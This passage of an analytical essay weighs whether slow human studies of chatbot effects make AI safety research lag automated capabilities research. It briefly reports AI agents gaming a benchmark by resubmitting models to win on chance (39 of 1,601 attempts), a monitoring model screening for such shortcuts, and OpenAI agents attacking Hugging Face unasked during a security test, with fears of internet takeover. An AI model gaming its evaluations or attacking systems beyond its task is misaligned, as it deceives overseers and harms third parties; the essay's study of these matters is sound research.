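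The forecaster admits that the result is sensitive to the weights, and that the model leaves out human bottlenecks and how much of the work can happen in parallel, which are the two things the human-study argument is about.

Including long studies of users would push the result further towards capabilities, but only if one of the factors were changed. A trial of letter-writers needs hardly any chips, so it might score 9 in the forecaster's scheme for being limited by labour rather than computing power. But it is limited mostly by time, which labour cannot supply. If waiting counted against an area as much as a shortage of chips does, and the trial scored 2 instead of 9, its overall score would drop by two points, more than the gap between the averages. With such studies as a sixth safety area, this correction alone would lower safety's average by about a third of a point. These two scores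 are invented, but any plausible ones would move the result in the same direction.

Human bottlenecks would make much less difference to the five safety areas in the ranking, because those areas are mostly about models. Tests for dangerous abilities are a partial exception, since some measure how much an AI system helps real people with a risky task.

### When capabilities research waits on the world

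The strongest challenge to premise 4 concerns practice more than chips. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues that AI systems get good at what they can practise, and that for most valuable work they have nothing to practise on. Software is an exception because the internet is full of finished programs. For negotiating a contract or running a company, the internet mostly contains descriptions and advice. Reed compares training on these to learning chess from the commentary instead of the games.

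If a company used simulations to make up for the missing practice, its automated researchers in a data centre could not tell whether a simulated negotiation resembled a real one. Reed notes that even in software, where checking is relatively easy, human maintainers would reject almost half of the fixes that automatic graders accept on the SWE-bench benchmark. Some information, such as what customers will want from a product nobody has sold yet, does not exist in advance. He concludes that AI systems will become good at most work only through use in the real economy, which takes "serial time", as an exposure period does.

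One researcher Forethought interviewed made a similar point about robotics, protein folding and fusion, where data from the physical world would arrive extremely slowly compared with the labour available to study it. The researcher thought the best use of abundant labour might be to build laboratories that produce results faster.

Reed calls part of his case a guess, and it depends on how well AI systems transfer what they learn from one kind of work to another. If they learned new jobs as quickly as people do, they would need much less practice on each. He also accepts that AI may soon automate AI research itself, so his argument does not count against premise 4 for coding and the other skills that AI development depends on.

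Real-world feedback takes longer for some tasks than others. Millions of people use AI systems, so a developer can learn within a day whether users accept a new model's code. It might take months to learn whether a contract was good, and years to learn whether a company was well run. Capabilities research on these slower tasks can involve waits as long as those in human trials.

Most of the AI abilities that matter most for studies of users can be measured quickly. Hackenburg and colleagues could measure whether an AI had changed someone's mind after a 14-minute conversation, but they had to wait five to ten months to measure how much of the change had lasted. A developer could therefore train a chatbot to be more persuasive, or more enjoyable to talk to, long before anyone knew the lasting effects.

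A company would, however, have to wait for the same week-24 letters as the safety researchers if it wanted to build an AI tutor that makes people better writers even after they stop using it. It could still sell the tutor without those letters.

Capabilities researchers may also have to wait for longer tests. METR measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete, based on how long those tasks take a skilled person. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* quotes METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview could manage tasks of at least 16 hours and was at the upper end of what METR could measure "without new tasks". A commenter on the forum forecast argued that this will slow capabilities research, because the natural way to test an AI that can do a week's work is to give it a week's work. The developer would then need to speed up the test or find a quicker substitute.

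However, a week of human work doesn't have to take an AI a week. If the AI works 30 times as fast as a person, as in the interviewers' scenario, it finishes a 40-hour task in 80 minutes, and the company can set it hundreds of tasks at once. The company still has to wait if the tasks involve delays, such as running an experiment or getting a reply from a customer, or if people have to do the tasks first so that testers know how long they take. The commenter also noted that research on efficiency mostly avoids the problem, because it aims to make a model cheaper without changing what it can do.

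### Whether progress has already sped up

If compute, serial experiments or missing data limited capabilities research as strictly as calendar time limits a trial, automation should have sped it up little so far. Cunningham and colleagues apply a more demanding test by asking whether AI progress would keep accelerating without any more people or chips. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score.

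By one estimate, 1% more research effort makes algorithms about 1% more efficient, and each 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to a model's score. If a model that is one point better made research 15% more productive, the extra research would add about one more point, and progress would sustain its own acceleration. If the productivity gain were smaller, each improvement would lead to a smaller one, and the effect would die out.

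One estimate of the gain compares two of Anthropic's models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. When the older model came out, it was not clear that AI made engineers any faster. In April 2026, Anthropic's engineers guessed that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, well short of the 15% at which each point would lead to another. At 9%, one point would lead to about 0.6 of a point more, and that to about a third of a point.

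This calculation is rough. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' guess is very likely too high, which would put the true figure even further below the threshold. But an average over 16 points hides any recent rise, and they expect the gain per point to be growing. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

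Progress can speed up without passing this test, and Anthropic's estimates suggest that it has. In July 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 5 did not cross its threshold for "dramatic" acceleration due to AI. This was in the model's system card, the document that describes its abilities and risks. In the September card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Infobae reports that Anthropic estimated 1.7 times in the card for a later model, Haiku 5.5.

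METR's figure in November was 1.9 times the pace before October 2025, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This is higher than the figure for Haiku 5.5 because METR included models Anthropic had not yet released. The Indian Express quotes METR as confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Ajeya Cotra of METR said that, from her reading, Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

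METR noted that its estimate might be too high because the index measures tasks that are easy to check, and because progress between 2023 and 2025, the baseline for comparison, may have been unusually slow. Reed would expect automation to help most on easily checked tasks, so progress on the index could double in pace while the ability to run a company improves much more slowly.

The doubling is good evidence that a shortage of chips has not yet stopped extra labour from speeding up capabilities research, but much weaker evidence about how large the speedup can get. If AI has made Anthropic's staff four times as productive, as they guessed in April, a doubled pace fits the economists' formula with a ρ of 0, which implies no upper limit on the pace. If it has made them 12 times as productive, as they guessed in October, the same doubling fits a ρ of about −0.8, and progress could never exceed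 2.3 times the old pace without more chips. Neither guess is reliable, and the index reflects a whole year of progress rather than one month. METR's researchers, who saw Anthropic's internal data, changed their minds about the possible bottlenecks several times during their investigation. Anthropic redacted their analysis of those bottlenecks from the published report.

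## Whether slow human studies delay safety research as a whole

METR's estimate suggests that automation has already sped up capabilities research at one company, while the letter-writing trial still takes at least 24 weeks. On the strong reading, safety research as a whole falls behind. That would happen only if other safety work were waiting for trials like this one, which is premise 5. Premise 5 could be false even if all the other premises were true, because a slow study delays only the people who need its results.

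### The steps that set the finishing date

In project management, the critical path is the chain of steps that sets a project's earliest finishing date. Each step on the path needs the one before it, so a week's delay to any of them delays the whole project by a week. A step off the path has slack, meaning it can run somewhat late without delaying anything else.

Suppose a company wants to release a new chatbot. Its engineers need 30 weeks to test it for dangerous behaviour and fix what they find. Meanwhile, another team runs the letter-writing trial, which ends in week 24. A committee then takes two weeks to decide on the release using both sets of results, and the chatbot comes out in week 32. The trial could have ended six weeks later without delaying the release.

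If automation makes the engineers' work ten times faster, they finish in week 3. The committee still has to wait for the trial, so the chatbot comes out in week 26. The trial takes as long as before, but it is now on the critical path. If the committee decides it can do without the letters, the chatbot comes out in week 5 and the trial does not delay it.

Speeding up everything else can therefore put a slow study on the critical path, but only if someone needs its result for their next step. Sometimes the research itself creates that need, since a team can't test whether a remedy restores a lost skill until people have lost the skill. Rules can also create it. The two months of follow-up in the COVID-19 vaccine trials were on the critical path because the FDA wanted those data before it authorised a vaccine.

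### What safety research needs from people

Safety research can be sorted by how much it needs from human participants, and for how long.

| What the research needs | Example | Time participants need |
|---|---|---|
| No human subjects | Training a model to refuse harmful requests that users have disguised | None |
| Brief human judgements | Testing whether non-experts can find errors in AI-written research | Hours or days |
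| Slow change in people | Testing whether months of chatbot use weaken people's writing | Months |

Research on a single topic, such as sycophancy, can need automated tests, short human studies and long ones. A benchmark can measure how often a model abandons a correct answer because the user disagrees, with no human present. A panel of readers can judge in an afternoon whether a reply is flattering. Finding out what flattery does to people takes longer. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes an experiment in which three weeks of conversations with a sycophantic AI affected how people sought advice and how satisfied they were with their real-world social interactions.

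Nobody seems to have measured how much safety research falls into each row. The five safety areas in the forum forecast of automation were mostly about models, so if that list is representative, the bottom row contains only a small share of the research.

### Automated researchers and ten alignment failures

An experiment from August 2026 shows how fast the work in the top row can be done. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten kinds of misbehaviour that researchers already knew how to measure, including sycophancy, deception and revealing private information. For each one, five AI agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours.

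Each agent read a survey of existing methods, proposed a way to train the misbehaviour out of a small open model, and wrote it up before seeing any results. A monitoring model then checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the test questions. If the code passed, the agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored it. The agents posted their results to a shared forum, so each could build on the others' findings.

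The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

closed = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

If the untrained model scores 0.6 and a perfect score is 1, a method that reaches 0.8 has closed half the gap. Chen and colleagues combined three to five benchmarks by taking their geometric mean. A method that closes half the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third scores zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it about 0.33. This makes it harder to succeed by exploiting a quirk of one test. They also rejected any method that significantly damaged the model's performance on tests of maths, general knowledge or following instructions.

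Each failure had one further benchmark that was hidden from the agents. For all ten failures, the agents' top method beat the untrained model on this benchmark. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and reduced the misbehaviour in almost all of the longer conversations with an automated auditor.

Twenty-eight people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to beat the best human idea on each of the seven. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The people could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, some of which were bound to score well by luck. The agents also had little to beat on three of the seven failures,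 because no human idea improved every benchmark without harming general ability.

A second comparison is better evidence of whether the agents need human direction. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two sets of runs did about equally well.

The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, most often by resubmitting the same model, hoping to score higher by chance. In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on the automated audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training.

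This is strong evidence that safety research in general does not have to wait for people, but it applies only to failures that public benchmarks or automated audits can measure, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. They add that the tests are only proxies for how a model behaves in real use, and that they did not check whether the improvements survive further training. They also expect harder failures to appear only when agents work for days at a time. Each experiment would then take far longer, and alignment might improve more slowly than capabilities.

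Dependence and skill loss are well outside the limit. When five agents split 150 attempts, each makes about 30, one after another. If every attempt had needed its own 24 weeks of exposure and follow-up, the work would have taken nearly 14 years. The agents could make a model less sycophantic in two days, but their benchmarks could not measure how much less its users would come to depend on it.

### Research that is hard to check

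Safety research without human subjects may also lag, for a different reason. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2026), distinguishes crisp tasks from fuzzy ones. Crisp tasks have a clear test of success, such as whether a proof is valid, while fuzzy tasks have no clear test and reasonable experts may disagree about the answer. The dangerous tasks are fuzzy ones on which human judgement is also systematically wrong, because training an AI on human approval then teaches it to make the mistakes that people miss.

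Capabilities researchers can usually check their work against a benchmark. Alignment researchers want to know whether a powerful model will do something harmful when it has the chance. They can't safely test this directly, so they have to rely on indirect evidence and judge how much it proves.

Combining that evidence is also difficult because the studies may share a mistake. Suppose ten studies each find no sign that a new model is secretly pursuing its own goals, and each kind of study would miss such a model one time in five. If the misses were independent, all ten studies would miss it about once in ten million cases. But if there is a 5% chance that all ten rely on the same false theory of how models behave and miss the problem because of it, the chance that they all miss it is at least 5%. AI researchers with the same training may share assumptions more often than human researchers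 do.

Carlsmith is somewhat reassured that evaluation problems also slow the automation of capabilities research and other valuable work, which gives companies a reason to solve them. He also thinks much alignment research resembles biology, physics or computer science, where human evaluation has a decent record. But he worries that AI may progress too quickly for the solutions to arrive in time for alignment research.

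Safety research visibly lags if people insist on checking every result, because their hours become the limit. If they stop checking, the research appears to keep pace, but its errors go unnoticed and would not show up in any measure of speed. Bowkis and colleagues fear the second outcome more, because a company could then release a dangerous model believing it was safe. A randomised trial of letter-writers has almost the opposite problem, since its result is relatively easy to interpret but comes late.

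### Institutions as the obstacle

*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that structural barriers limit automated alignment research, which depends on building institutional capacity that more intelligent systems do not supply by themselves. It disputes the assumption that alignment research will speed up as AI systems become more capable, and so keep pace with the danger. Some forecasters who hold that assumption expect most alignment work to happen within a critical period of 6 to 12 months.

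A critical period that short would leave time for one 24-week human study, or at most two in succession. But institutions also affect whether anyone starts such a study and uses its results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that outside researchers have limited access to records of how people use chatbots. Companies also have less reason to invest in preventing harms that are spread thinly, appear late or are hard to trace. Both problems affect studies of slow change more than they affect a benchmark for disguised requests.

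The experiment with the ten failures also illustrates the role of institutions. The agents worked quickly because other people had already built and published benchmarks for those failures. The equivalent for dependence on chatbots would be a validated early marker, and validating one takes a long study.

### How much of the lag each explanation covers

Waiting on study participants explains nearly all of the delay in research on slow changes in people. Even with perfect checking and helpful institutions, 24 weeks of exposure and follow-up would remain. Waiting on participants explains almost none of the delay in other safety research, unless that research needs results from the slow studies.

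The difficulty of checking results probably explains the most about alignment research as a whole. Poor feedback was the main reason safety scored lower than capabilities in the forum forecast. Bowkis and colleagues give good reasons for the difficulty but don't estimate how much time it adds. Institutional barriers can affect every kind of safety research, but they are the hardest explanation to weigh because many of them, such as slow hiring or poor coordination, could also hold back capabilities research. They can explain a gap between the two only if they hold back safety research more, as missing incentives and restricted access to data plausibly do.

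### The case that slow results belong at the core

Denton and colleagues would object to treating studies of slow change as a separate branch of safety research, as the discussion so far has done. They would say these studies bear on how developers train every chatbot. Developers commonly ask people which of two replies they prefer, then train the model to give more replies like the preferred ones. This is a good way to benefit users only if what people like now is a good guide to what helps them over time. Denton and colleagues call neglecting these long-term effects "alignment myopia".

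Suppose users compare a chatbot that writes their letters with one that only comments on their drafts, and 80% prefer the first. A developer who trains on those preferences will move the model towards writing everything. If the week-24 letters then show that people who used the commenting chatbot write better, the developer has spent 24 weeks training in the wrong direction. In that case, the developer needs the slow result to know what to train for.

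Social media recommendation systems are a precedent for measuring long-term effects on people. According to Denton and colleagues, these systems first optimised for clicks and likes, and platforms later moved towards long-term measures when they saw that clicks and likes diverged from users' interests. But most of the new measures tracked whether people kept coming back, which can make addiction look like success. A long study helps only if it measures the right outcome, and people can reasonably disagree about what that is.

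Denton and colleagues also report that evidence from long studies usually arrives after developers have built the model, and rarely influences its training or testing. Part of the reason is institutional, because a finding about GPT-4o could still inform the training of later models. A developer can also train on its best guess and correct that guess when trial results arrive. Training continues in the meantime, so slow studies delay the choice of a good training target without delaying the next model.

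A stronger argument for premise 5 is that if AI systems take over most safety research, human reviewers will have to judge work they no longer do themselves. Denton and colleagues point out that AI use may erode the expertise people need to supervise AI. A researcher who hasn't debugged an experiment for a year might miss a fault in an agent's code that they would once have noticed. A slow loss of skill among a few hundred reviewers could then undermine even research that has no human subjects.

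There is little evidence that slow human studies delay safety research as a whole. Bengio and colleagues describe the idea that weaker human decision-making could impair oversight of AI, and call such large-scale effects highly speculative. A laboratory could also take precautions without waiting for a trial. Every week, it could have each reviewer check some work without AI, and plant errors in the work to see how many they catch. Each test would take an hour or so, and the laboratory would see a decline in scores within months. Finding out whether the reviewers recover would take a longer study, but the safety research could continue in the meantime.

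### Why the gravest risks need not wait

The opposing case is that work on the harms AI companies worry about most doesn't have to wait for long human studies. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a security test, although nobody had asked them to. Amodei fears that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet with a network of hijacked computers. Engineers can look for that behaviour in a new model straight away, without first finding out whether people who used the last model for three months have lost a skill.

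Requiring a human trial before every release could do harm. If a new model is much less likely to help a criminal than the one it replaces, a rule that delays it for 24 weeks leaves people using the more dangerous model.

Li and colleagues, who argue that safety research neglects slow harms, accept much of this. They do not rank slow harms above catastrophic ones or ask for certainty before release, though they note that accumulated effects could contribute to a later catastrophe. They object specifically to inferring that a system is safe for months of use because testers found nothing wrong in a sample of its replies. A safety assessment can avoid that error by stating which harms its tests could not have detected.

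### Acting before the results arrive

Policymakers face what Bengio and colleagues call an evidence dilemma. Acting early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for proof may allow harm that earlier action would have prevented. At least 700 million people were already using leading AI systems every week when Bengio and colleagues wrote, so a 24-week study of chatbots takes place while chatbots are in general use.

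Li and colleagues suggest matching the evidence to the product's role, so that a tool that does one isolated task needs less evidence than a companion that remembers its users and advises them every day. Many products would then avoid slow human studies. But general-purpose chatbots do both jobs, so the company would have to decide feature by feature. For example, adding long-term memory might need a trial, while improving arithmetic would not.

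Staged release can limit how many people a mistake affects. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of users first, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*, though the concern was the model's dangerous abilities rather than its users' habits. To study slow harms, a company could choose the early users at random. Suppose it gives a new companion feature to 5% of users for 12 weeks, extends it to 25% if the first tests look acceptable, and decides about everyone else in week 24. By then, total exposure will be 15% of what an immediate full release would have produced, and the users without the feature will provide a comparison group. Some early users would have to give up the feature in week 12 so that the company could see whether any effects last. If the feature turns out to be good for people, users will have missed most of its benefit during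 those 24 weeks.

A safeguard is easier to justify on weak evidence if the company can undo it. Software settings are easy to change, but users may not readjust as easily. One user, for example, grieved when an update made a companion chatbot colder. It therefore seems better to start with the cautious setting than to test for dependence by making a chatbot colder after people have become attached to it. The company could start with a less friendly manner, or with memory that stays off until the user turns it on, and relax the setting if the trial goes well.

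Li and colleagues want each safeguard to address a specific problem. If a chatbot keeps reassuring someone without good reason, it could admit uncertainty and raise other explanations. If it keeps relying on a mistaken assumption about the user, it could ask whether the assumption is right. They warn against making a chatbot confrontational whenever a conversation becomes repetitive, because research on social media suggests that showing people opposing views doesn't always help. A time limit on conversations would miss several of these problems.

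Li and colleagues also use social media as a guide to what companies should monitor after release. Reviewers who check single posts will miss a feed that persistently shows someone a narrow range of views, because each post can be acceptable on its own. In one study, people whose expressions of moral outrage won approval were more likely to express outrage later. In another, social media use went with better moods in some adolescents, worse moods in others, and little or no difference in the rest, so an average would have hidden the ones who were doing badly. Monitoring should therefore follow the same people over time. Li and colleagues use the comparison only to raise questions about chatbots, since the two technologies may affect people differently. They hypothesize that chatbots could influence people more tightly, because a chatbot writes a new reply to each person and may remember what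 that person said last month.

To monitor whether users are becoming dependent, a company has to keep and analyse some of their most private conversations. Li and colleagues would limit how much data the company collects and how long it keeps the data, which would also prevent it from detecting very slow changes.

### What a slower pace would buy

None of these measures changes the pace of AI development. In 2026, several prominent people proposed changing it. Amodei wrote in September that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of disaster if companies used the time to advance alignment.

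That much time would fit two to four successive 24-week rounds of exposure and follow-up if each round started the day the last one ended. If the surrounding work is included, even at ten times the usual speed, one complete letter-writing study would fit in a year and three in two years. In the earlier example of four linked studies with unlimited labour, two would be finished in the first year and two in the second.

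The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists Amodei's purposes for slowing AI development as operational excellence, aligning models with human values, understanding their inner workings, and more testing and evaluation. Most of that research needs no human subjects, or needs them only briefly, so his case for slowing down does not depend on chatbots having lasting effects on people.

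He also thinks earlier calls for a pause made little sense, including the 2023 open letter that asked companies to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. He asked what anyone would have done with the time, since models were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or cyberattacks. Researchers could have used the six months to study users, because people were already writing letters with chatbots in 2023 and that was enough time for one round of the trial. But they could have run the trial without a pause, since it needed only an existing chatbot.

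Slowing frontier AI development would not shorten a trial, but the tested model would be less out of date when the results came in. A slowdown would help most with harms that only future models might cause, because it would leave more time between model generations.

Amodei (November 2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes legislation that would include risk assessments, outside evaluators, speed limits on AI systems improving themselves, and a slower frontier. He still considers stopping development infeasible and undesirable. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, replies that making the risks very small would take many years, and that the United States could not slow down for that long without an agreement with China. He does not believe that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to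 align superintelligent AI, even with AI's help. If he is right, the slowest human studies would fit easily into the time that alignment research needs anyway, since five years would allow ten six-month rounds.

Neither proposal would start a human study by itself, and researchers could study today's chatbots without waiting for either. If a team had volunteers ready on 12 September 2026, the day Amodei published his first essay, it could have had its week-24 letters by 27 February 2027, whether or not anyone had slowed down.
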